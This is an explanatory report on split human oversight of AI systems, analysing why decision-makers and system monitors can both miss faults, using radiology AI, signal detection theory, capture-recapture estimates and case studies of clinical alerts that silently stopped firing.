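# Failures missed by both the decision-maker and the system monitor when oversight of an AI system is split

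## The two people who oversee one AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it risks causing harm. Often more than one person does this. For example, a hospital may use software to look for bleeding in the brain. When the software flags a region of a patient's head CT, a radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans, judges whether the flag is right, writes the report and, if there is a bleed, calls the neurosurgeons. A clinical safety officer, who does not read the scans, tracks how many the software flags, how often radiologists disagree with it, and whether either figure changes over weeks. The radiologist does not normally see these figures.

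Job titles differ between fields, so general names help. The *decision-maker* is the person with knowledge of the field who acts on individual outputs, such as a doctor, a trader or a content reviewer. The *system monitor* is the technical person or team that watches how the system behaves over many cases. "Technical" describes the monitor's work more than their background. For example, clinical safety officers in the English health service are clinical staff with training in digital safety (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*). Oversight is *split* when the decision-maker and the system monitor are different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as a worked example of how to organise oversight.

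The Mayo Clinic in the United States splits oversight in this way. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms there that together run more than 10,000 times a week. For four of them, radiologists look at each result in a viewer and press accept, rework or reject. IT staff get automatic emails when a run fails or uses too much memory, and the development team reviews weekly charts of run counts, failures and changes in the incoming images.

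Many hospitals have much less than this. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, write that radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored after deployment. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States and found that the most common monitoring method was manually comparing past AI results with the radiology reports. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to English health service organisations and found no documented safety assurance for 70.1% of the digital tools on which they got data. That figure includes tools that don't use AI, but it suggests that in some places the second role is mostly nominal.

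### Why organisations separate the roles

Gaube and colleagues stress that their framework describes roles, not individuals, so one person can hold both roles. For example, one radiologist could use the software, correct its errors and track its error rate.

The most obvious reason to split oversight between two people is that the two jobs require different expertise. Reading a head CT requires knowing neuroanatomy and weighing the image against the patient's history. Deciding whether a rise in alerts is due to chance, a software fault or a change in the patients requires statistics and some knowledge of how images travel from the scanner to the model. Time is another reason. Radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues named a lack of resources for monitoring as one of their biggest difficulties, and recording AI errors adds to an already heavy workload.

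Another reason to make the monitor independent of the decision-maker is that one person's duties can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also guard against unfairness in the AI that ranks them. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager may neglect the duty to guard against it. Giving that duty to somebody else removes the conflict.

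Companies outside the organisation often do part of the monitoring. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, assigns surveillance of the product to the manufacturer, which has its own legal duties, and local monitoring to the hospital department. It adds that the dashboards and audit trails may be held by a platform supplier, separate from the company that built the model. The role of system monitor can therefore be split among a safety officer, a vendor's engineer and a platform company, each with part of the data.

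### What each of them sees

The table below follows Gaube and colleagues' head-CT example. Its last row is partly an inference from the weaknesses they list in each side's tools.

| | Decision-maker: the reporting radiologist | System monitor: the safety officer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | One scan, with the AI's flag, highlighted region and confidence score; the patient's history and earlier scans | Alert rates, clusters of disagreements, incident reports, IT tickets and processing times across all patients |
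| How soon | During the reading, while the patient waits | Weekly or monthly; sooner after an incident or a software update |
| What they can change | This patient's report, the order of the reading list, an urgent call or a second opinion | Which patients the software covers, its settings, staff training, or whether it runs at all, usually through a committee or the supplier |
| What they cannot see | Whether the same error is happening to other patients, and how often | What a particular scan showed, and any error that nobody recorded |

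The radiologist works from *case-level evidence*, which is what a single patient, order or post can show, while the safety officer works from *aggregate evidence*, which exists only in statistics over many cases. They also act at different times. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight, in which people watch in real time and can intervene immediately, from asynchronous oversight, in which they review logs or audits periodically. A radiologist who overrules the software can protect the patient whose scan is being read. By the time a monthly chart shows a problem, the patients it covers have gone home or had surgery, so the officer can protect only later ones.

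Much of what the monitor sees is a by-product of the decision-maker's work, so their two views are not independent. For example, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that once software reports X-rays alone, hospitals lose the audits that compare its readings with a radiologist's. The paper suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

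### Errors, labels, overrides and drift

Here, a *false positive* is a flag on a scan that shows no bleed, and a *false negative* is a bleed that the software does not flag. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* evaluated three such tools over more than 15 months of routine use. One tool processed 1,071 head scans, of which 283 contained a bleed. It flagged 264 of those and missed 19, and it also flagged 60 scans that had no bleed.

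That tool draws a radiologist's attention to its false positives but not to its false negatives. Of its 324 flags, 60 were wrong, nearly one in five, and someone had to take a second look at each. It raised no flag in the 19 cases it missed, so a radiologist would learn of those errors only by finding the bleed unaided.

To count either kind of error, the monitor needs an *outcome label*, a later record of what was true. The Royal College of Radiologists would ideally take it from pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. In practice, the monitor often has to use the report. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, proposes treating the radiologist's final report as the truth because nobody can compute a tool's accuracy in real time. But the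 report can be wrong. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covered 3,902 examinations, two radiologists both missed eight bleeds that at least one of three AI tools had flagged. A monitor who scored the tools against those radiologists' reports would have marked the correct flags for those bleeds as false alarms.

An *override* is a decision-maker's rejection or dismissal of an AI output. Overrides appeal to a monitor because they arrive quickly and take no extra work to collect, but an override records only a disagreement, and the radiologist may be wrong. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, only two agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression.

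*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can degrade a system even if its software stays the same. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system altered the contrast and processing of the images. The share of studies that the AI flagged for recall tripled, to nearly half. Staff noticed, and a new threshold brought the rate back to normal. This drift was easy to notice because it added so much to the staff's workload. If the upgrade had lowered the rate instead, staff would have had fewer flags to deal with and less reason to ask why.

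### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues place the two roles within three layers of oversight. The radiologist provides *real-time oversight*, correcting, overriding or halting single outputs before they do harm. The safety officer provides *systemic oversight*, looking across many cases and changing the system or how people use it by retraining a model, redesigning an alert or rewriting a protocol. Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators provide *compliance oversight* by enforcing regulations and contracts.

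The compliance layer may not catch what the real-time and systemic layers miss. In the head-CT example, its signals are audit findings, adverse event reports, patients' legal claims and whatever the other two layers pass on. Nearly all of these start with somebody having already recognised a problem. A negligence claim is an exception, since a patient can bring one when nobody in the hospital noticed anything, but it comes after the harm.

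Every layer of oversight follows the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions for monitoring. The relevant information must be available to the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. Information can be missing because a log is incomplete or because it is split across different systems. People can fail to notice it because a badly designed screen hides it or because earlier false alarms have worn them out. Intervening has two preconditions of its own, which are that the overseer must be able to act and that a workable action must exist.

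A case at the Mayo Clinic shows the third precondition failing while the first two hold. An algorithm there traces the arteries at the base of the brain and in the neck, and specialists check the tracing and build a 3D model from it. During 2024 the algorithm failed more and more often. Each time, a specialist had to trace the arteries from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists knew about the failures and often filed tickets, which went to the IT staff monitoring the algorithm. But each case looked unique, so for months neither group saw the pattern. Cook and colleagues found the cause only when they pooled the failures for an annual review. Many came from a new type of CT scanner, whose images were often too large and too finely sliced for the algorithm.

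### Four conditions, divided between two people

Sterz and colleagues argue that an individual overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if four conditions hold to a degree that suits the setting. *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not provide. *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about the situation, including an action that would reduce the risk. *Self-control* is the ability to choose that action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this ability away, as can a job so dull that the mind wanders. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

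Sterz and colleagues define oversight more narrowly than *Keeping an Eye on AI* does. They treat monitoring a system's performance as an extra duty that an overseer may have, not as part of oversight itself. Two years later Gaube and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, made monitoring a separate layer of oversight. The broader definition fits split oversight better, but the four conditions are still a good test to apply to each party.

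Suppose the software begins to miss small bleeds on scans from one new machine. A radiologist who spots such a bleed has full causal power over that patient's report and knows what to write in it. But the radiologist knows almost nothing about the wider fault, because an imperfect tool would miss some bleeds anyway, and has no authority to withdraw the software from the new machine. The safety officer is closer to that authority, though in Gaube and colleagues' example a governance committee restricts the software and a clinical lead suspends it. But the officer lacks knowledge of the fault, because misses appear in the monitoring figures only if radiologists record them.

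The remaining two conditions affect whether they do. A radiologist under time pressure may correct the report without recording the override. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that people who must file a report after every override may accept some outputs when they cannot easily justify rejecting them. For the radiologist, this is a small lapse in one case, but it also leaves an entry out of the officer's evidence.

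The two people may together have everything that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, and the oversight can still fail. The definition applies to each person separately. It lets several people share responsibility for a risk if each of them meets the conditions, and it sets group responsibility aside for simplicity. If one person has the knowledge and the other has the authority, neither is an effective overseer until they share the knowledge, and they have to do so in time. *Escalation* means passing a problem to someone with the authority or knowledge to deal with it, which can happen only if somebody has recognised the problem.

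Sometimes neither the decision-maker nor the system monitor sees any sign of the failure. The Royal College of Radiologists offers a hypothetical case in which an emergency department uses AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child with a brain bleed is scanned, but the software does not cover children, so the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue and the radiologist reaches it several hours later. Until then, the radiologist has no flag to question. A safety officer monitoring alerts and overrides would have nothing to review either, because the scan produces neither. The radiographer who took the images sees the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming that the software will move the scan up.

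A *jointly missed failure* is one that neither the decision-maker nor the system monitor recognises in time to act. Such failures are more common when their blind spots overlap more. The practical questions are which failures fall into that overlap, what information would expose them, and which of the two people should receive it.

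## How a failure can escape both parties

### Two detectors, each with a threshold

Signal detection theory describes any detector, whether a person or an alarm, by two quantities. *Sensitivity*, often written d′, is how well the detector can tell a signal from background noise. The *threshold*, or criterion, is how much evidence the detector needs before it reports a signal. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in AI outputs.

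An accuracy score combines the two quantities. Suppose two radiologists each review 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are wrong. One misses 60 of the errors and wrongly challenges 20 correct outputs. The other misses 20 errors and wrongly challenges 60 correct outputs. Both are right 920 times, but the first misses three times as many errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI-assisted decisions often overlook this difference because they measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, but not whether the tool's design shifted the person's threshold.

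The system monitor has a sensitivity and a threshold too. A monitor who asks for an email whenever the error rate passes 12% has chosen a threshold. The alarm's sensitivity depends on how much a fault changes the error rate compared with its usual monthly variation. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms. The monitor needs better evidence to reduce both misses and false alarms.

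### The chance that both miss

If the decision-maker misses 30% of faults and the monitor misses 40%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 12% escape both. That is correct only if the misses are statistically independent. The general formula has one more term:

P(both miss) = P(decision-maker misses) × P(monitor misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two people tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. With miss rates of 30% and 40%, the share of faults that both miss could be anything from zero to 30%.

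Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, show how a positive covariance can arise even between two people who never influence each other. If the first person misses a particular fault with probability *a*, the second misses it with probability *b*, and they search separately, then both miss it with probability *a* × *b*. But *a* and *b* vary from fault to fault, so the average probability that both miss a fault is the average of *a* times the average of *b*, plus the covariance of *a* and *b*.

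Suppose that half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and that each person misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. If their misses are otherwise independent, both miss 1% of the easy faults and 81% of the hard ones, so 41% of all faults escape both. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 50% would give only 25%. If instead the faults that are hard for one person are easy for the other, only 9% of faults escape both.

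Littlewood and colleagues estimated these quantities from an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. Computer science students learned either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers, who looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs.

| | Checkers missed | Testers missed | Product of the two | One checker and one tester both miss |
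|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| Program 2 | 44.0% | 49.3% | 21.7% | 17.9% |

The last column is calculated from the miss rates for each fault, since the students did not work in pairs. The covariance was slightly positive in Program 1 but negative in Program 2, because the two methods had different weak points there. For example, 94% of the testers missed one fault in Program 2 that only 15% of the checkers missed. Two checkers working separately on Program 2 would have missed 25.3% of the faults, so replacing one with a tester would have helped, even though testers were worse on average.

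Split oversight can benefit in the same way, since case-level and aggregate evidence tend to reveal different faults. A second doctor would share more of the first doctor's blind spots than a monitor does.

Other features of split oversight raise the covariance. Some faults, such as an alert that silently stops firing, leave neither person anything to see. A wrong input can feed both the decision-maker's screen and the monitor's dashboard. Both people may be used to the same background rate of errors, so neither reacts to a few more. Each may also check less carefully because the other is also checking.

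The monitor's reliance on the decision-maker is another source of dependence between their misses. The railway model leaves it out because it assumes the two search separately. Suppose a doctor misses a certain kind of fault half the time. The monitor looks only at the doctor's overrides, and catches 80% of the faults the doctor noticed and none of the rest, so it misses 60% of all the faults. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 30% as the share missed by both, but the true share is 50%, because the monitor misses every fault the doctor misses. This monitor may still help get faults fixed, but it finds none that the doctor hadn't already noticed.

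### A laboratory changes its units

In a worked example, a hospital group uses an AI system on 10,000 cases a month, and 10% of its outputs are wrong. A laboratory that supplies blood results for 2% of the cases changes its units, so a glucose result of 90 milligrams per decilitre becomes 5 millimoles per litre. Clinicians see the new unit beside the number and read it correctly, but the AI system receives only the number. Its error rate rises to 60% in the 200 affected cases, which raises the overall rate from 10% to 11% (0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 60%).

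Each month the monitor audits 500 random cases against the eventual diagnosis. The measured error rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The monitor's alarm goes off if the measured rate is more than two standard errors above the usual 10%, or above about 12.7%. With a true rate of 11%, the alarm goes off about one month in nine. It has nearly an even chance of staying silent for six months, during which the fault causes about 600 extra errors.

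The clinicians are no better able to notice the failure. There are 100 of them, with 100 cases each, so even a clinician who recognises every error sees the monthly number rise only from about ten to about eleven.

| Group of cases | Cases a month | Errors before | Errors after | Usual variation (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician's cases | 100 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| The monitor's audit | 500 | 50 | 55 | 7 |
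| All cases from the laboratory | 200 | 20 | 120 | 4 |

Changing the alarm's threshold does not help much. With a threshold of one standard error, the alarm would fire in about four months out of ten when the fault is present, but also in one month out of six when nothing is wrong. A larger audit would help, but to catch the fault in 80% of months at the original threshold, the monitor would have to audit about 7,500 cases, three quarters of the total.

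Grouping the cases by laboratory makes the fault far easier to detect. The 200 affected cases contain 120 errors where 20 would be normal, a difference of more than 20 standard deviations. Even the existing audit of 500 cases would be enough, because it includes about ten from that laboratory, with about six wrong instead of the expected one. If the system were working normally, six or more errors in ten cases would occur in about one sample in 7,000. So the monitor already has the data to find the fault but has no particular reason to look at that laboratory.

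The laboratory told clinicians about the new units, so they have a reason to suspect a fault. But they don't know that the AI system ignores units, and they can't see that its errors cluster. The monitor has the logs but never got the laboratory's notice. The joint-miss formula treats the two as separate detectors, and when they work separately, they usually both miss this fault. They can find it in an afternoon if they check the logs and the notice together.

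Routinely comparing laboratories would work in this example, provided that the logs record which laboratory supplied each result. But a monitor could also group cases by scanner, ward, age band, software version and combinations of these. If a two-standard-error alarm goes off by chance in about one group in 40, a monitor who checks 400 groups each month gets about ten false alarms. A stricter threshold would remove most of them but would also miss some smaller real faults. A monitor who knows what has changed can make one comparison instead of hundreds. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* similarly notes that knowing about upcoming technical or clinical changes helps teams plan adjustments before those changes disrupt a model.

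### How real monitoring data behave

Averages can hide large changes in real data too. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. They tracked a model for detecting 14 kinds of abnormality. Its average performance stayed roughly flat through the first wave, even though the hospitals were now X-raying patients with a new disease. A statistical test that compared the new images and model outputs with earlier ones detected the change, but with a delay.

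Average performance may have stayed flat because the change did not harm the model's accuracy, so this result is not evidence of a missed failure. But a monitor who watches only average performance would not learn that the patients had changed. Kore and colleagues also tested a change in the mix of hospital sites in the data. Average scores moved by less than 3%, and scores for individual abnormalities were the most likely to show the change.

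Sample size also limited the tests on inputs. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, the test never gave a significant result with samples of 500 images. With 4,000 images, it detected a 40% increase. They point out that a small provider may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023), an algorithm searched for groups of patients for whom the best predictions had changed from one year to the next. Using an outdated model worsened predictions much more within those groups than across the whole population. Some of that difference is expected because the algorithm was looking for such groups, but averaging over the whole population also dilutes the effect, as in the laboratory example.

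A similar case occurred in practice at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation. Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronic patients are at risk of being hospitalised, so that nurses can follow them up. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit monitored those inputs. One stayed stable from January 2018 until a change of test kit in March 2023, then gradually diverged over the next 18 months. The paper presents this as a success for monitoring, and adds that the drift could have affected predictions if the model had relied more on that input. The case supports monitoring inputs as well as errors, but it does not show how quickly anyone would have noticed a more harmful change.

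Because input checks need no outcome labels, the monitor in the units example could have seen on the first day that glucose values from one laboratory had fallen to about an eighteenth of their usual level, but only if somebody had set up a check on that input for that laboratory. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists many other things that can shift laboratory data, including new batches of reagents, different analysers, and changes in how staff take samples or code diagnoses. Laboratory and clinical staff are likely to hear about many of these changes before the monitor does.

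### Why meeting does not guarantee sharing

Even if the two people talk, they may still miss the failure, because groups are often bad at bringing out facts that only one member knows. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which each member's share of the facts favours the wrong option but all the facts together favour the right one.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive attributes and four negative ones. Candidates B and C had four of each. The remaining attributes were neutral.

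In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of its eight positive ones, and those two were different for each member. In one version, each member also read all of B's positive attributes but only one of its negative ones. Each group as a whole still had every fact, and the researchers warned participants that others might have information they lacked.

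Among the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion did not correct the initial bias. Where the facts had tilted everyone towards B, individual support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. In every divided group that chose A, at least two members had favoured A from the start.

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at first, since disagreement might draw out more facts. To test this, they gave half the members of some groups information that favoured B and the other half information that favoured C. These groups chose A no more often.

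Their explanation has two parts. First, a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, it comes up 30% of the time when one person knows it and 76% of the time when all four do. Second, people tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their current preference. Consistent with this, after the discussion members of the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already known. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, also list information overload among the causes that researchers have reported.

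A group's decision can depend on information that its members don't all have. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups discussed shared information more, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

A meeting between a clinician and a system monitor could go the same way. Both know that the system makes some mistakes and that this month's figures look normal. Only the clinician knows that the laboratory has changed its units, and only the monitor can see which cases went wrong. The clinician has no trouble reading the results, so the change seems irrelevant and not worth mentioning. Both may leave the meeting more confident that nothing is wrong.

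It is uncertain how far these experiments apply. In the original study, students made a single choice among imaginary candidates, whereas colleagues who work together for years may learn what to ask each other. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* also suggests that groups may overlook less if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. The question of whether a laboratory has changed its units has such an answer. On the other hand, the students met in person to make a decision and knew that their information might differ, whereas many decision-makers and system monitors have no regular meeting.

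### Estimating what both missed

Software engineers use *capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count wild animals, to estimate how many defects two inspectors have both missed. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. The larger the share of marked animals in the second batch, the smaller the population probably is. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) sets out the calculation for defects.

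Suppose that over a year decision-makers find 30 distinct faults in an AI system, monitors find 20, and six faults are on both lists.

| | Monitors found it | Monitors missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers found it | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Decision-makers missed it | 14 | 56 (estimated) | 70 (estimated) |
| Total | 20 | 80 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The monitors found 20 faults, including six (20%) of the 30 that the decision-makers found. If the monitors also found 20% of all faults, there were 100 in total. The two groups together found 44 different faults, so an estimated 56 escaped both.

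This figure is rough because the overlap is only six. One more shared fault would reduce the estimated total to 86, and one fewer would raise it to 120. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman that corrects for bias in small samples. Here it gives a total of 92, with 48 missed by both.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent and that all faults are equally easy to find. If some faults are hard for both parties, the estimate is too low because of the covariance in the joint-miss formula. If the earlier example with easy and hard faults has 100 faults in all, each party finds 50, and 41 of those are the same. Capture-recapture then estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the two parties have found 59 different faults, so they appear to have missed only two when they have actually missed 41.

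The counts of 30, 20 and six would be the same if the system had another thousand faults that neither party could ever find, so the estimate leaves such faults out. Communication between the parties also makes the estimate too low, because the overlap grows when monitors learn of faults from override records or a doctor phones the monitor about one. To use the method, an organisation would have to record who found each fault first-hand, before the two parties share their findings. Negative covariance, in which each party finds what the other misses, makes the estimate too high. A low estimate is the more dangerous mistake here, because the faults of most concern are hard for both parties to find.

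*Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a correction for inspectors whose findings are correlated. Two lists supply only three counts, though, which are not enough to work out the total, the two detection rates and the correlation between them, so the correlation has to be obtained separately. One way to measure it is to plant known faults, as the railway experiment did, and record which ones each party finds. For an AI system used on patients, this would have to be done in a test copy or with clearly controlled dummy cases. It would also measure only how well people find the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant.

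A biased estimate can still help an organisation decide what to do. El-Emam and Laitenberger judge the method by whether it leads to the right decision about reinspecting a document. If an organisation has good reason to think its estimate is too low, it should look harder when the estimate is already alarming and put much less trust in an estimate that is reassuring.

### Why known cases are a biased sample

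Published accounts of jointly missed failures have a similar problem, because they include only failures that somebody eventually found. Suppose sudden and gradual failures are equally common, but people eventually discover 90% of the sudden ones and 10% of the gradual ones. The record would then contain nine sudden failures for each gradual one.

Which failures get recorded also depends on where people look. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most of the institutions and research groups it covered used ad hoc methods to monitor their AI. The chief medical informatics officer of a major academic medical centre recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything", and that the centre began by checking once a year. A hospital that doesn't monitor its AI will report few failures however many occur,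 and may appear to get worse when it starts monitoring.

Failures are also more likely to become public if they cause a large financial loss, lead to a lawsuit or draw a regulator's attention. Investigators know the outcome and can search the logs for its cause, so a warning that was one of thousands at the time may look obvious in the final account. Public cases can show that a mechanism exists and how it works in detail, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, and they don't include the failures that both parties are still missing.

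## Alerts that stop firing

A *silent omission* is an output that should have appeared but did not, with no message to report that it was missing. Some of the best-documented examples come from *clinical decision support*, hospital software that reminds clinicians about tests and warns them about prescriptions. Most of these alerts follow rules that hospital staff wrote by hand. They are older and simpler than AI, but hospitals divide the work in the same way. Clinicians act on individual alerts, and a technical team maintains the rules.

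### Why silence looks normal

Suppose an alert should fire for one patient in 50. The clinician sees no alert for the other 49 whether or not it works, so only the patient who needs it can reveal a fault. A clinician who recognises that need unaided may not notice that the alert is missing. Counting patients without an alert would not help one clinician much either. A working alert has about a two in three chance of not firing for 20 patients in a row, and that chance falls below 5% only at about 150 patients.

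The system monitor is better placed to notice that an alert has stopped, because a hospital-wide count of each alert would soon reveal it. But a monitor who checks only that the software is running, reports no errors and produces roughly its usual total of alerts would miss the fault. The software logs no error when a faulty rule fails to trigger an alert, because it has followed the rule as written.

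### Two reminders that went quiet

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had built its own outpatient record system, so the researchers could read the source code and interview the developers.

The first fault involved amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that commonly causes an underactive thyroid. An alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The alert's rule recognised amiodarone by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 that code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the record system for a different study. The alert failed to appear for several test patients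 who had been on amiodarone for more than a year and had never had the test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

The alert faded slowly because patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. Patients who started the drug later had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year on the drug, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell only as patients with the old code stopped the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

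Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing firings by fitting a trend to the periods when the alert was working, allowing for weekends and for growth over time. The trend predicted 33,293 firings during the fault, but the alert fired 23,519 times, so 9,774 firings, or 29%, were missing. The number of patients affected is probably smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

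A simple model shows how hard the decline was to see. If 40% of patients stop taking amiodarone each year and the same number start, the alert would still work for 60% of the patients it should cover two years after the code change, and for 36% after three years. It would lose about 28% of its firings over the period, close to the actual estimate. The expected number of alerts was about 28 a day. In the model, that number falls by about one each month, while chance alone makes the daily count vary by about five. Clinicians also had reason to think the alert was working, since they still saw it for some patients.

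After this discovery, the researchers graphed the daily firings of all 201 active alerts and saw that one for lead testing had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children, and this alert suggested a blood test for two-year-olds who had no result from the past six months. The matching alerts for children aged one, three and four had kept firing throughout.

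The cause was hard to find. Engineers were supposed to record every edit in a change log, but the log had no edits to this rule since 2006. An automatic audit log did list edits, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct their dates and order. The researchers had old backup tapes restored and found that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one on the child's sex and one on smoking status, without specifying which values would satisfy them. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never fire. The researchers suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. In that case, the engineer would have tested the other rule and had no reason to check this one.

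The alert was faulty for 850 days and failed to fire an estimated 176,708 times, or about 208 times a day. Again, the number of children affected is probably much lower, because the alert regenerated each time a new user opened a child's chart. Somebody eventually removed the stray conditions, also without recording the change, so the researchers found the fault only after it had ended. A *liveness signal*, a regular message showing that a component is running, would not have exposed the fault, because the software was still running the rule. A test patient who should trigger the alert would have exposed it, as happened by accident with amiodarone.

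### Extra alerts get noticed

The other two faults in Boston produced too many alerts. In one, programmers tidied the reminder-processing code during a software upgrade. The change was not supposed to affect how reminders worked, but it made them fire for the wrong patients, often several times. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Many users reported the problem immediately.

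The other fault affected an alert that suggests aspirin or a similar antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who are not taking one. The alert relied on a separate service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After somebody rebooted that service's server, a database problem made it report that no drugs were antiplatelets, so the alert fired for patients who were already taking them. Users began complaining almost at once, but the technical teams needed several weeks to find and fix the fault, which was in a different system from the alert.

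| Fault | Expected firings | Actual firings | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test alert, code change | 33,293 | 23,519 | More than three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test alert, stray conditions | 176,708 more than actual | Not given | 850 days | Researchers' graphs, after it had ended |
| All alerts, software upgrade | 380,835 | 1,240,017 | A few days | Many user reports at once |
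| Antiplatelet alert, classification service | 24,751 | 94,343 | 19 days | User reports, almost at once |

A similar mistake can silence an alert or set it off wrongly, depending on the rule. The thyroid rule fired only when it recognised a drug, so an unrecognised drug silenced it, while the antiplatelet rule fired unless it recognised a drug, so unrecognised drugs set it off. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes the same pattern with laboratory codes. If a laboratory changes the code for a monitoring test, the alert may keep asking for a test that the patient has already had. Whether a clinician notices a coding mistake can therefore depend on how the rule happens to be written.

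The faults also differed in size. The upgrade fault more than tripled the total number of alerts, from the roughly 380,000 the system would normally have fired over those few days. At that normal rate, the missing lead alerts were well under 1% of the daily total, so a monitor watching only the total would not have noticed them.

Smaller increases can go unnoticed too. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. They confirmed four malfunctions that neither analysts nor users had identified. In three, alerts were missing. In the fourth, an edit to a rule at least doubled the firings of another antiplatelet alert, which had been firing about 200 times a month. A few extra alerts a day across a hospital may not bother anyone enough to report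 them.

The three missing alerts in Oregon had mundane causes:

- An alert made sure that doctors ordering enoxaparin, a blood thinner, used a standard set of orders. It responded only to a dummy entry in the drug list, and routine maintenance replaced that entry with the real drug. Firings fell from 60 or more a month to fewer than ten. They didn't reach zero, because some doctors had saved the dummy entry among their favourites.
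- Staff switched off a flu vaccine alert at the end of each season. In two seasons nobody switched it back on, because the analyst who normally did so was on leave.
- An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need for calculating chemotherapy doses, applied to one clinic's department code. The hospital retired the code, and the alert stopped.

Each of these changes seemed reasonable to the people who made it. The pharmacy staff who updated the drug list had no reason to think about an alert, and the analysts who maintained the alert did not know the list had changed. Doctors ordering enoxaparin found the drug they were looking for.

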